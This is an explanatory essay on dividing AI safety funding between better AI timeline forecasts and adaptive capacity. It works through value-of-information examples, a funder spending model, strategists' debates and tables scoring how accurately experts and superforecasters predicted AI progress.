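# Adaptive capacity or better forecasts: dividing AI safety effort when timelines are uncertain

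## The choice between forecasting AI timelines and preparing to adapt

AI safety is the work of keeping advanced artificial intelligence from causing serious harm, and AI governance is the part of that work that concerns laws, institutions and agreements between states. People in both fields expect AI systems to become capable enough to change the world profoundly. They have to plan for this without knowing when it will happen, and their estimates differ by decades.

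An *AI timeline* is an estimate of when AI will reach a stated level of capability or impact. It is most useful as a probability distribution over years, because a single date doesn't show how uncertain the forecaster is. The level that matters most for long-range plans is *transformative AI*, AI that changes civilization on the scale of the agricultural or industrial revolution. Forecasters also talk about *artificial general intelligence* (AGI). *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) for the research organization RAND, defines AGI as the ability to do most economically valuable work at or above human level. AGI and transformative AI could arrive years apart, because offices, factories and armies would still have to adopt a system that can do most jobs.

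An organization can fund work to improve these estimates, and it can also fund *adaptive capacity*: the people, money, information, legal powers and prepared plans that let it change course in time. The timing requirement is demanding, because a response that takes five years to build does little good if the warning comes two years ahead.

### The next dollar

Anyone with a budget can divide it between forecasting and preparation, and hardly anyone proposes to stop forecasting altogether, so the practical question is where the next dollar or hour should go. Policy writers still often present the two as alternatives. For example, a May 2026 briefing paper from the World Economic Forum's Global Future Council on Artificial General Intelligence holds that policymakers face a problem of preparation, not prediction.

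Let V(F, A) be the expected value of the outcome when an organization puts F into forecasting and A into adaptive capacity. Comparing V with and without any forecasting is of little help to a manager deciding how to spend her next $1 million. She needs to compare the slopes ∂V/∂F and ∂V/∂A at her organization's current levels of investment. Even if forecasting has been enormously valuable so far, it may be a poor use of the next $1 million if forecasters have already found most of what is easy to find. A ministry that has never looked at a timeline may therefore gain more from forecasting than a research group that has read all of them. Each slope also depends on the other investment, because a warning is worth little to an organization that cannot act on it, and the ability to act fast is worth less when warnings always arrive late.

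Sarma and colleagues ask what better forecasting adds at the margin if the right strategy puts adaptive capacity ahead of bets on particular dates. They answer that forecasting infrastructure supports the adaptive strategy, because decision-makers can use good indicators to tell what to watch and when to revisit a policy. This is a reasonable defense of work on indicators, but a weaker defense of work that mainly produces a more precise estimate of the year advanced AI will arrive.

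Their report also outlines what the money could fund. For forecasting, researchers could rebuild influential models from scratch and vary the assumptions. One candidate is Biological Anchors, Ajeya Cotra's 2020 model, which projects when the computing power available to AI developers will match estimates of what the human brain uses. Funders could also pay for tournaments on milestones six to 24 months away, which would give forecasters a track record that others can check.

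To prepare to adapt, a government could hire technical staff who can evaluate AI systems, or write contingency plans in case advanced AI arrives early. It could also do the legislative and administrative groundwork for retraining programs and for benefits that follow workers between jobs. Sarma and colleagues expect that groundwork to take years, so it has to start before any layoffs do. RAND's *Europe and the geopolitics of AGI* recommends a much cheaper step, which is for the president of the European Commission to order a report on how prepared Europe is.

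Monitoring AI capabilities helps with both forecasting and adaptation. METR, an independent evaluator, measures AI agents by the length of the software tasks they can finish, based on how long a human expert would need. Forecasters use those measurements in their models. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) shortened its timelines partly because METR's newer data showed faster growth. A government could also use the measurements to decide when to act. Sarma and colleagues suggest that if AI systems can complete software projects of several weeks on their own, planners should revise any plans that assumed longer timelines. METR's work could therefore be counted under either forecasting or adaptation, and whichever one includes it will look like much better value.

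### How wide the distributions are

The table sets three 2026 forecasts beside an older survey. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, published his distribution in an essay early in the year and had not changed it when he spoke to Wiblin (2026) in July, in *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*. Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid progress, is a leading figure among those who expect transformative AI soon. The expert panel comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), for which the institute polled AI scientists, industry leaders, economists and policy researchers between April 20 and May 11. The older survey polled AI researchers in 2023, and Sarma and colleagues discuss its results at length.

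| Forecaster | Milestone | Median | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toby Ord | AI that could take over the world if it had the wrong goals, and that at least doubles the rate of scientific progress | 2038 | 80% interval: about 3 years to more than 100 years away |
| Daniel Kokotajlo (early 2026) | AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | 2030 | 80% interval: 2027 to after 2050 |
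| Expert panel (spring 2026) | Most panelists agree that AGI exists: a commercial system that beats 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of their useful non-physical tasks, for at most five times the labor cost | 2050, if it happens before 2100 | 25% by 2039 and 75% by 2065, on the same condition |
| AI researchers (2023) | Machines that outperform people at every task | 2047 | 10% by 2027 |

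Ord's 80% interval leaves a 10% chance of a date before about 2029 and a 10% chance of a date more than a century away. Kokotajlo's distribution is narrower but has the same lopsided shape. It peaked in 2028, yet he gave only a 27% chance that the milestone would arrive by then. He put 28% on the current US presidential term, 35% on the next, 13% on the one after that and 24% on everything later. Someone who hears only "2030" will probably prepare for a date between 2029 and 2031, and so ignore most of the probability in Kokotajlo's distribution.

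The dates in the table assume that the milestone comes before 2100, and the panel's median expert gave that an 80% chance. Multiplying the table's probabilities by 80% gives roughly 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, so the chance reaches 50% some time after 2050. These figures are rough because the medians for the two questions may come from different people. The panel's superforecasters, who have strong forecasting records, also gave 80%, with a conditional median of 2047. The institute asked when most panelists would agree that AGI exists, which could be some time after a laboratory first has it.

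Some of the spread in forecasts comes from how the question is worded. The researchers surveyed in 2023 gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, but put the same chance on full automation of labor only by 2116. The two dates are 69 years apart, although many readers would take the descriptions to mean nearly the same thing.

But definitions do not explain everything. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that participants in the previous year's survey gave a median of 2030 for AI that is better than people at every cognitive task. We would expect some difference from 2047 because this definition leaves out physical work and the survey is more recent. Those two factors seem unlikely to explain the full 17-year gap, and the two surveys also polled different groups of people.

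The distributions also change over time. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, Wiblin (2026) says he recorded a video on why experts' timelines had lengthened over the previous year, but they had begun to shorten again before he could publish it. In April, Kokotajlo and his colleague Eli Lifland brought their medians for expert-level AI forward by about a year and a half. Their forecasts shortened slightly again in August, in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), where they also settled on forecasting when milestones would arrive if progress went as fast as is technically feasible. A planner who uses those dates has to account separately for the chance of a deliberate slowdown. Nobody can yet check the accuracy of forecasts about AGI itself.

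### Ordinary risk and deep uncertainty

An insurer can set a premium without knowing which houses will burn down next year, because it knows roughly how many will and trusts the statistics behind that number. This is ordinary risk, where the outcome is unknown but people can calculate what to do using the probabilities from an accepted model.

*Deep uncertainty* means that the parties to a decision do not know, or cannot agree on, which model, probabilities or values to use. RAND's *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration* (2025) lists water planning, energy and coastal resilience as fields where it is common.

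Uncertainty about AI timelines is deep because people don't agree on a probability distribution. A wide distribution alone would not make it deep. If everyone accepted Ord's, which is very wide, planners could still weigh each option by its chances and choose the best. But Sarma and colleagues observe that people with similar training, in the same organization and looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions.

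METR's measurements show that AI agents are completing longer and longer tasks. To turn this trend into a date for a milestone, a forecaster has to decide what task length corresponds to that milestone and whether growth will stay exponential or speed up further. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* concedes that it is unclear whether any finite task length corresponds to the automated coder it is trying to date. It adds that people disagree strongly about the shape of the curve, in ways that lead to vastly different predictions. More data on present systems would be of limited help in settling that disagreement.

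Values matter too. An official and a venture capitalist could accept exactly the same forecast and still want different things done, because they weigh security against innovation differently.

Ord turns deep uncertainty back into ordinary uncertainty. He treats lasting disagreement among experts as a reason to hold one very broad probability distribution, and then plans with that. Other planners decline to merge the rival views because the merged figure may rest on weights that nobody can defend. Much of the argument over planning methods is about whether to merge such views.

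Forecasting and preparing to adapt put the steps of planning in a different order. A planner who predicts first gets the parties to agree on how likely each future is, works out what each option would achieve in each future, and picks the option with the best average result. If the parties cannot agree on the likelihoods, the process stalls at the first step, and anyone who dislikes the conclusion can attack the forecast without discussing the policy.

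A planner who tests first starts with a proposed plan, runs it through many possible futures, and looks for the conditions under which it fails. She then tries to repair it or prepare a switch to another plan. Suppose the plan is a four-year program to write safety standards for AI systems. It fails if transformative AI comes in two years. It may also fail if transformative AI comes in ten years and the leading developers are by that point in countries that never joined. She might next ask how much it would cost to have a rough version ready in six months. She still uses probabilities, but only late in the process, to decide which failures are likely enough to pay to avoid.

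### Collingridge's dilemma

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described the underlying difficulty in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). A young technology is easy to steer, but people do not yet know enough about its effects to say where it should go. By the time they know, industries, habits and laws have grown up around it, and changing it has become slow and expensive. In one of his examples, a British royal commission early in the twentieth century judged dust from untarred roads to be the most serious problem with motoring, before cities had spent decades building around the car.

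Forecasting aims to tell us more about a technology while it is still easy to steer, whereas adaptive capacity aims to keep it steerable once its effects are known. Collingridge had little faith in forecasting and instead recommended decisions that are easy to reverse and systems that stay easy to correct. His problem was somewhat different from the one about timelines, though. The commissioners mainly needed to know what mass motoring would do, rather than when it would arrive. Similarly, knowing the exact year transformative AI will arrive would still leave us mostly ignorant of its effects.

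Planners in other fields have had to act under deep uncertainty for decades, and three of their methods are relevant to AI. Robust decision making grew out of arguments at RAND in the 1980s over combat simulations that nobody trusted to predict a war. Planners use it to find the conditions under which a plan fails, and *The coordination gap in frontier AI safety policies* (2026) proposes using it to test AI policy strategies against hundreds of plausible futures without relying on contested forecasts. Adaptive pathways took shape in Dutch water management, where engineers have to build without knowing the future sea level. Governments use it to decide in advance which observed changes will move them from one course of action to the next. Economists developed real options analysis by applying the reasoning behind stock option pricing to mines, oil fields and factories, and flood planners later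 borrowed it. It puts a value on being able to take an expensive step later without committing to it now.

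## What a better timeline forecast is worth

A forecast helps an organization only if it changes what the organization does. If a foundation would make the same grants whatever a forecasting project found, the project is worth nothing to the foundation, however accurate. Decision theorists use the term *value of information* for the expected gain from deciding after learning something instead of before. To calculate it, they need a list of options, the payoff of each in each possible future, and the chance of each future.

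### Three plans and two futures

A hypothetical AI safety organization is choosing a plan for the next several years. Transformative AI will come either soon or late, and the organization gives "soon" a 40% chance. Under the Sprint plan, it spends everything on work that produces results within a year or two, such as testing models that companies are about to release. Under Build, it trains people and funds basic research that will take a decade to mature. Under Flexible, it does some of both and keeps part of its money and staff uncommitted. The payoffs below are made-up numbers in arbitrary units.

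| Plan | AI comes soon | AI comes late | Expected value at a 40% chance of "soon" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sprint | 10 | 4 | 6.4 |
| Build | 1 | 12 | 7.6 |
| Flexible | 7 | 9 | 8.2 |

Leave Flexible out for the moment. The best the organization can do without a forecast is Build, which is worth 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 12 = 7.6. Now suppose a perfect forecaster will reveal the truth before it has to choose. It will pick Sprint if AI is coming soon and Build if it isn't, and can expect 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 12 = 11.2. Perfect foresight therefore adds 3.6, which is also Build's average regret, its shortfall from the best plan for whichever future arrives. In general, if u(a, s) is the payoff of plan a in future s:

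Value of perfect information = Σₛ P(s) · maxₐ u(a, s) − maxₐ Σₛ P(s) · u(a, s)

In the first term, the organization chooses after learning the future, and in the second it chooses before. The difference between the two terms is the most that any forecast on this question can be worth to it.

Real forecasters make mistakes. If m stands for what the forecaster reports, the organization can only choose the best plan given m:

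Value of imperfect information = Σₘ P(m) · maxₐ Σₛ P(s | m) · u(a, s) − maxₐ Σₛ P(s) · u(a, s)

Suppose the forecaster is right 70% of the time, whether AI is coming soon or late. She will report "soon" with probability 0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.3 = 46%. Given that report, the chance that AI really is coming soon rises from 40% to 0.28 / 0.46, or 61%. Sprint is then worth 7.65 and Build only 5.30, so the organization switches to Sprint. In the other 54% of cases she reports "late", the chance of "soon" falls to 22%, and the organization stays with Build, which is worth 9.56. The average over both reports is 8.68. This is 1.08 better than deciding without her, less than a third of the improvement a perfect forecaster would provide.

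With Flexible available again, the organization can get 8.2 without a forecast, so perfect foresight adds only 3.0. The 70% forecaster loses a larger share of her value. When she reports "soon", Flexible is worth 7.78 and still narrowly beats Sprint, so the organization sticks with Flexible. Only a report of "late" changes its plan, from Flexible to Build, for a gain of 1. That happens 54% of the time, so her forecast is worth 0.54, half its earlier value.

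Flexible is the best plan when the chance of "soon" is between 33% and 62.5%. Build is better below that range, and Sprint is better above it. The organization could spend a year on research that moved its estimate from 40% to 60% and still end up with the same plan.

| How often the forecaster is right | Gain with only Sprint and Build | Gain with Flexible available |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 0 | 0 |
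| 60% | 0.24 | 0.12 |
| 70% | 1.08 | 0.54 |
| 80% | 1.92 | 1.32 |
| 90% | 2.76 | 2.16 |
| 100% | 3.60 | 3.00 |

For someone deciding how to spend the next dollar, the differences between rows matter more than the rows themselves. Forecasts that are right 57% of the time or less are worthless with or without Flexible, because neither possible report would change the plan. Between 57% and 71%, having Flexible as an option halves the value of each extra point of accuracy. Above 71%, a "soon" report is convincing enough to justify Sprint, and each extra point is worth the same as it would be without Flexible.

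In this example, a better forecast can also be worth more than flexibility. An organization that starts with only Sprint and Build gains 0.6 by adding Flexible and 1.08 by hiring the 70% forecaster. If the two cost the same, it should hire the forecaster, as long as she is right more than about 64% of the time. Adding Flexible after that gains only another 0.06, so the two are substitutes here. Flexibility can also make a forecast more valuable, for instance when it lets an organization act on a warning that it otherwise couldn't.

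Forecasting researchers often use "value of information" in another sense, to mean how much an answer changes people's beliefs. *CruxBench* (Dai, Piao and colleagues, 2026) tests whether language models can think up questions whose answers would help settle a larger one. It scores each question by how much the price on a prediction market shifts when the answer comes in. This is used to estimate the expected fall in entropy, a standard measure of uncertainty. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Conditional Trees*, eight superforecasters estimated how the answers to different questions would change their probability that AI causes human extinction by 2100. Among questions due to resolve in 2030, those that came from structured expert interviews were on average nine times as informative as popular AI questions from two forecasting platforms.

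Such scores help screen out uninformative questions, but they don't account for the decision the forecast will inform. On the entropy measure, the 70% forecaster provides about 0.11 bits of information whether or not Flexible is available, even though having that option halves her value to the organization. A finding that moved the organization's estimate from 35% to 60% would not change its choice, while a much smaller move, from 36% to 30%, should lead it to switch to Build.

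### Cook's model of an AI risk funder

A funder can spend any share of her money in any year, so she rarely has to choose among three fixed plans. *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (Cook and Corlouer, 2022) models these spending decisions for a single funder who controls all the philanthropic money set aside for AI risk.

Each year the funder decides how much to spend on safety research and how much on influence over AI developers and policy. The rest earns a return. Research and influence together make up her preparedness, and the chance that AGI goes well rises with preparedness along an S-shaped curve, slowly at first, then steeply, then slowly again. She chooses the spending schedule that maximizes

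U = ∫ p(t) · Q(t) · e^(−dt) dt

where p(t) is the probability density of AGI arriving at time t, Q(t) is the chance that it goes well if it does, and d is a discount rate. The discount rate is 2% a year and mainly covers other catastrophes that would make the work useless. The funder starts with about $4 billion, which grows by 20% a year at first and by 8.5% eventually. Returns to spending diminish quickly: if she doubles her yearly research budget, her stock of research grows only 1.23 times as fast.

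Cook (2022), in *How important are accurate AI timelines for the optimal spending schedule*, used the model to estimate the loss from planning around the wrong timeline. His "short" timeline has a median of 2027 and his "medium" one a median of 2039. He found the best spending schedule for each, then calculated how well it does if the other timeline is correct. He did the same with an alternate model of capacity instead of money, in which a team can either build up its skills and staff or "crunch", meaning use them up on direct work. The table gives his results for the case where making AGI go well is moderately difficult.

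| Model | Funder was certain of | Right timeline | U with the old schedule | U with the right schedule | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Money | Medium | Short | 0.178 | 0.213 | 20% |
| Money | Short | Medium | 0.127 | 0.172 | 35% |
| Capacity | Medium | Short | 0.113 | 0.134 | 18% |
| Capacity | Short | Medium | 0.148 | 0.217 | 45% |

The larger gains go to people who were sure that AGI was close and then learn that they have more time. Someone who wrongly expects AGI by 2027 spends money that would have kept growing, or wears out a team that could have trained others. (The summary at the top of Cook's post reverses the two directions, but his utilities and discussion agree with the table.)

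These percentages are much higher than what a funder should expect to gain from research on timelines, because they apply to someone who was certain and wrong. A funder who gives the short and medium timelines a 50% chance each, and follows the medium schedule in the money model, gets 0.178 if the short timeline is right and 0.172 if the medium one is, for an average of 0.175. If she could find out which was right before choosing a schedule, she would average 0.1925, so settling the question is worth at most 10% to her. The same calculation for other starting beliefs never gives more than about 11% in the money model, or 12% in the capacity model.

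A partial answer about timelines is worth even less. Cook found little or no gain when a funder's credence in short timelines changed by less than 10 percentage points, and very little from a move between 40% and 60%. This is expected near an optimum, where the loss grows roughly with the square of the error, so a slightly wrong schedule does almost as well as the best one. In the money model, however, a small rise in credence in short timelines can sometimes shift the best schedule sharply toward early spending.

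A reliable warning shortly before AGI arrives appears to be worth more than settling which timeline is right. Cook and Corlouer also ran a version with a "fire alarm", after which the funder knows the arrival date and can spend quickly. When she had six months' notice and could spend 10% of her money in that time, her utility was 36% higher than with no alarm. With a year's notice and 20% of her money, it was 56% higher. These runs used different settings from Cook's, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but they are several times his upper limit on the value of settling the timeline. Nobody knows whether there will be such an alarm, and it would only help a funder who still has money and knows what to buy with it.

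All these numbers depend on guesses. The model has about 40 adjustable inputs, and Cook wrote of his estimates, "I've spent at least five minutes thinking about each, sometimes no more." Cook and Corlouer estimated the starting budget at $4 billion by taking a share of the wealth committed to effective altruism, the movement that supplied most of the philanthropic money for AI safety. More than half of that wealth belonged to Sam Bankman-Fried, whose exchange FTX collapsed a few weeks after they published, leaving the estimate out of date. In their model, a funder who starts with half as much money loses about 31% of her utility, so misjudging the budget could easily reduce utility more than misjudging the date.

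The model also leaves out safety research by outsiders, which Cook and Corlouer consider its biggest weakness, especially for people with long timelines. It assumes that the funder can't delay AGI and that the returns to her spending follow the same curve every year. The money model divides spending only into research and influence, so it doesn't count any value a forecast might have in choosing between particular projects.

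One of its results was that the AI risk community should have been spending more, whether the median date for AGI was 2030, 2040 or 2050. In 2022 the community was spending at most 3% of its capital a year. With moderate difficulty, the best average rate up to 2030 was about 30% for a 2030 median, 12% for 2040 and 10% for 2050.

### The case for ignoring most timeline updates

Miles Brundage, who was then working on policy at OpenAI, argued in 2022 that many decisions in AI policy should be mostly the same across the range of AGI dates that informed people debated. Whether AGI was ten years away or thirty, he thought companies needed better ways to assess the risks of their models, developers needed to coordinate, governments needed competent staff, and serious regulation had to get started. He accepted that the difference between one year and 100 would change what people should do.

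He also thought that forecasters had already done their most valuable work. Early surveys and reports established that AGI this century was plausible, which gave many people a reason to take the subject seriously. Most people who were going to be convinced already had been, and one more survey would probably not move the rest. *Clarifying the kind of timelines work I think is low-importance*, a reply to his post, finds real value in work that brought people to a 10% or greater chance of AGI, but much less in settling whether the chance by 2050 is one third or two thirds.

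Between 2020 and 2022, Brundage and his colleagues were confident that AI would get much better at producing text and images. They were right, but this didn't help them prepare very much, because somebody still had to study each new system once it existed, work out its particular risks and bring other organizations into the discussion.

Holly Elmore, who leads PauseAI US, a group campaigning for an indefinite pause in frontier AI development, argued more sharply in 2025 that a plan affected by every new forecast is too fragile and should be replaced with a sturdier one. She granted that a careful estimate can be worth making, both to guide your own work and to persuade others. But she had seen people drop projects that would have reached full strength in 2029 and spend months looking for something faster, which usually turned out to be worse. They were treating the median date as a deadline,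 as if work finished later wouldn't count.

The formulas above assume that people update correctly on a forecast and then pick the best option, in which case the value of information can't be negative. It can easily be negative for people who misread the forecast, as those in her examples did. This is a better reason to teach people how to use forecasts than to stop making them.

In *AGI Timelines Are Mostly Not Strategically Relevant To Alignment*, johnswentworth (2022) estimated how close AI takeoff must be before its date affects what alignment researchers should do. Alignment research is the technical work of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend. He estimated that implementing, testing and deploying the best alignment idea available at any given time would take at most about 18 months. If takeoff is further away than that, he argued, researchers should look for better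 ideas, whether they have ten years or 100. For recruitment and training he put the threshold at about five years, since a talented beginner may need three to five years of study before contributing much.

johnswentworth's test is useful, but its result has changed since 2022. He could say then that most forecasters were very confident that takeoff would not come within 18 months. By early 2026, Kokotajlo was giving a 10% chance of expert-level AI by 2027. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, Ord, whose timelines are much longer, puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at about one in five. By johnswentworth's test, timelines are now relevant to whom an organization hires and trains, and on Kokotajlo's forecast they are close to being relevant to research too.

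### Decisions that do depend on the date

Carl Shulman, a researcher on the long-term effects of AI, replied to Brundage that some interventions are expensive enough to use up nearly all the money available to effective altruism. His examples were investing in a leading AI company, chip production, and US political spending. Before committing billions, a funder has to multiply the benefit by the chance that powerful AI arrives while the investment can still make a difference. If that chance doubles, the funder can justify paying twice as much for the same result.

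Better forecasts can be worth more for expensive projects because even a small percentage of a very large budget is a lot of money. Suppose that each doubling of spending buys the same additional benefit, and that the correct probability calls for a budget of $1 billion. A funder whose estimate is half the correct probability will spend $500 million and lose about $190 million in net benefit. If her estimate is only 10% too low, she loses about $5 million, which is tiny compared with the budget but would still pay for a good deal of forecasting.

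Brundage doubted that these investments were as sensitive to timelines as they looked, since a stake in an AI company could also help shape norms and policy over a longer period. Still, he said that if he rewrote the post he would probably mention them as a prominent counterexample. johnswentworth was less impressed by the related idea of buying chips or chip companies. He expected manufacturers to raise output within about two years and new firms to enter the market within about five, so the purchase would only make sense if AGI was very close. But this makes the decision highly sensitive to the chance of AGI within about five years.

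Slow projects also lose value when AI comes early. As another reply to Brundage pointed out, a technology that needs 30 years to take effect is less than half as important if your median date for AGI is 20 years away. The discount is much smaller for projects of ordinary length. On Ord's timelines, a five-year project keeps about 80% of its value. A discount that small should change the decision only if a faster project was already nearly as good.

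Alignment researchers disagree about whether to value slow projects less when timelines may be short. A commenter told johnswentworth that some theoretical work, such as defining what an agent is, becomes useful only after years of effort. He answered that good foundational work usually solves problems that many approaches share, so parts of it become useful along the way. *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research* (2025) argues instead that researchers can hand an unfinished agenda to AI systems once those systems can do research. The early human work would then help determine which directions the systems can take up. This works only if people can trust the systems with alignment research before the systems become dangerous, so the argument depends on the order of these events rather than their dates.

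Daniel Paleka gave johnswentworth another reason to care about timelines. If AGI comes within ten years, he argued, the first dangerous systems will probably resemble today's, so methods for inspecting today's models are more likely to work on them. johnswentworth agreed that researchers badly need to know what kind of system will come first, but thought they should study that directly instead of inferring it from a date. This distinction can help a funder choose among forecasting projects, because a study of which designs are likely to reach AGI could redirect a research program even if it left the expected year unchanged.

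The case for timeline forecasts is stronger in policy. Zach Stein-Perlman, another commenter, said that people who work on policy consider timelines relevant and use them to set priorities. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) gives examples for scenarios in which AI research is fully automated in 2027, 2035 or 2045. Supporting a candidate for a state legislature makes more sense if automation comes in 2035 or later, because by then the candidate may hold a more powerful office. Outreach to students and building an AI safety community in China also need time to produce results, and the Chinese government's attitude will probably matter more if automation comes late. Detailed safety plans based on existing techniques are most useful if it comes by 2027. Forethought concedes that many strategies help across a range of dates.

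Elmore's critics pointed out that the date affects her own campaign too. Advocates should build relationships with Republicans if the current US administration will make the most important decisions about AI, but contacts among Democrats could be just as valuable if those decisions come after January 2029. In early 2026, Kokotajlo gave the current presidential term and the next fairly similar chances, so someone choosing which party to specialize in has good reason to want a better estimate.

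They also asked Elmore about Shulman's argument that pushing for a pause too early might waste the chance of getting one when AI is improving fastest and a pause would do the most good. She replied that trying to time it is too clever, and that people will respond better to a crisis if they have already heard of the idea. The underlying disagreement is about whether campaigners use up political influence by exercising it. If they do, they need to know when to act, and a good forecast could be worth a great deal to them. But if success brings more influence, as Elmore believes, they should start now whatever the timeline.

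### Whether forecasts have changed decisions

A better forecast could change some decisions, but it is harder to find decisions that forecasts have changed. *Forecasting is Way Overrated, and We Should Stop Funding It*, by a former top-ranked forecaster on the prediction site Manifold, estimates that the effective altruism movement has put nearly $100 million into forecasting of all kinds. It reports finding hardly any cases where a forecast demonstrably led to a better decision. *Why forecasting fails decision makers* adds that even organizations that champion forecasting seldom use it for their own grants and plans.

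The chief executive of the Forecasting Research Institute said that its work had influenced AI companies' safety policies and advised senior US national security officials, but that most of the details were confidential. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether those decisions improved. The best public example comes from one of the institute's tournaments, where forecasters predicted that AI systems would soon max out most existing benchmarks. The tournament also showed that progress on those benchmarks had little to do with why people disagreed about AI's impact. Partly because of those results, the funder Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, invited proposals for better benchmarks. It could act on a forecast about which benchmarks would stop being useful without knowing when AGI would arrive.

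## How accurate AI timeline forecasts are and what more spending could buy

The tournament that helped persuade Open Philanthropy to look for better benchmarks is also one of the best public tests of how well people forecast AI. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute put 172 questions to 169 superforecasters and specialists in AI, climate, nuclear weapons and pandemics. Some questions were about the next few years and some were about the end of the century. By 2025 the institute could score 38 of them.

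The table, from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, shows the probability each group assigned to four AI results that later happened.

| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (high school competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
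| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

One such miss would prove little, since events with a 10% chance happen about one time in ten. Four misses in the same direction are more worrying, but they probably aren't independent failures, because anyone who underestimated how fast language models would improve was likely to miss all four.

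The same people were too optimistic about green technology. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. A funder therefore can't correct the AI forecasts by assuming that forecasters always underrate new technology.

### Whether skilled forecasters do better

Experts beat superforecasters on the AI questions, but over all 38 questions the groups were about equally accurate. The best and worst groups differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be due to chance. Experts and superforecasters both did far better than a sample of the educated public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

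However, individual participants failed to beat two very simple rules, predicting no change and predicting that the current trend would continue. It was fairly easy for these rules to do well, because many questions were about rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. Predicting no change would have worked terribly for AI benchmarks. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, which may have been enough to beat the no-change rule but not the trend rule.

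Drawing a trend line or taking the median of a set of forecasts costs very little. An expensive forecasting project needs to be more accurate than these methods to justify its cost, and most of the individual experts and superforecasters in the tournament were not more accurate.

### Forecasts a year or two ahead

The institute now runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a three-year survey that regularly asks new questions of AI experts, superforecasters and the public. Todd (2026) scored 18 months of AI forecasts, including his own as a panel member, in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. His forecasts on the two benchmarks below were higher than most of the panel's but still much too low.

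The table also includes the AI 2025 survey, in which hundreds of people made predictions about the end of 2025. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) report some of its results in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*.

| Forecast | Expected | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a test of very hard math problems (Todd) | 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming (Todd) | 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
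| Length of software task that AI completes 80% of the time, as METR measures it (panel experts) | 3.4 hours by the end of 2026 | 3.1 hours by May 2026 |
| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic (superforecasters) | $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software bugs (AI 2025 survey) | 88% by the end of 2025 | 81% |
| Combined revenue of leading AI companies (AI 2025 survey) | About half of the result | About twice the forecast |

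The METR forecast was nearly out of date before the survey closed. When the Forecasting Research Institute opened the survey on April 20, 2026, the longest task length was 1.5 hours. METR published the 3.1-hour figure on May 8, three days before the survey ended.

Todd attributes his forecasting errors to two mistakes. In early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often chose a number halfway between the old trend and the new one. That was a sensible hedge, but the faster trend continued. He also hadn't fully appreciated that benchmark scores tend to grow multiplicatively. Progress that raises a score from 2% to 4% would raise a score of 10% to 20%, whereas he had been expecting something more like 12%.

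SWE-bench is an exception, since people expected faster progress than occurred. Most forecasters were right that AI would not yet have large effects on economic output or employment. Leaders of AI companies were somewhat too optimistic, and Todd estimates that what they promised within six months usually took six to 18 months.

Some year-ahead forecasts are hard to score even when the year is over. On January 14, 2026, Ajeya Cotra predicted that by December the best AI would have about a 50% chance of completing software tasks that take a human 24 hours. The best figure then was about five hours. By March a new model had reached about 12 hours, and Cotra judged her forecast much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). But METR had few tasks that long, and its 95% confidence interval for the new model ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. Her central range of 15 to 40 hours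 falls inside that interval, so this measure could not have shown that another forecaster was more accurate.

The panel has revised its views only modestly since it began. It rates AI's expected impact by 2040 on Nate Silver's Technological Richter Scale, where electricity is an 8 and agriculture a 9. Between summer 2025 and spring 2026, the average rating rose from 7.86 to 8.06 among experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 among superforecasters.

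The forecasts behind these averages vary widely. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the most optimistic quarter of superforecasters expected AI to score at least 60% on LiveCodeBench Pro's hard problems by 2030, far above the median. The institute plans to identify the most accurate forecasters on such questions and then examine their views on other topics. If accuracy on benchmarks carries over to those topics, their views would be more useful to a funder than another median.

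### Mathematics

The forecasts were furthest off in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey, more than 1,000 AI researchers estimated when AI would solve an open problem on the level of the Millennium Prize Problems, seven problems that each carry a $1 million prize. Their median answer was about 2054. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one of the Millennium Prize Problems in September 2026, although formally validating the result could take several years. By October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems.

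The institute's panel did somewhat better. According to the news site Aigazine, it gave a 20% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem or substantially help to solve one by 2030, and a 60% chance by 2040. An event with a 20% chance is not very surprising when it happens, though this one seems to have happened more than three years before the deadline. Todd had given it a 7% chance by the end of 2027.

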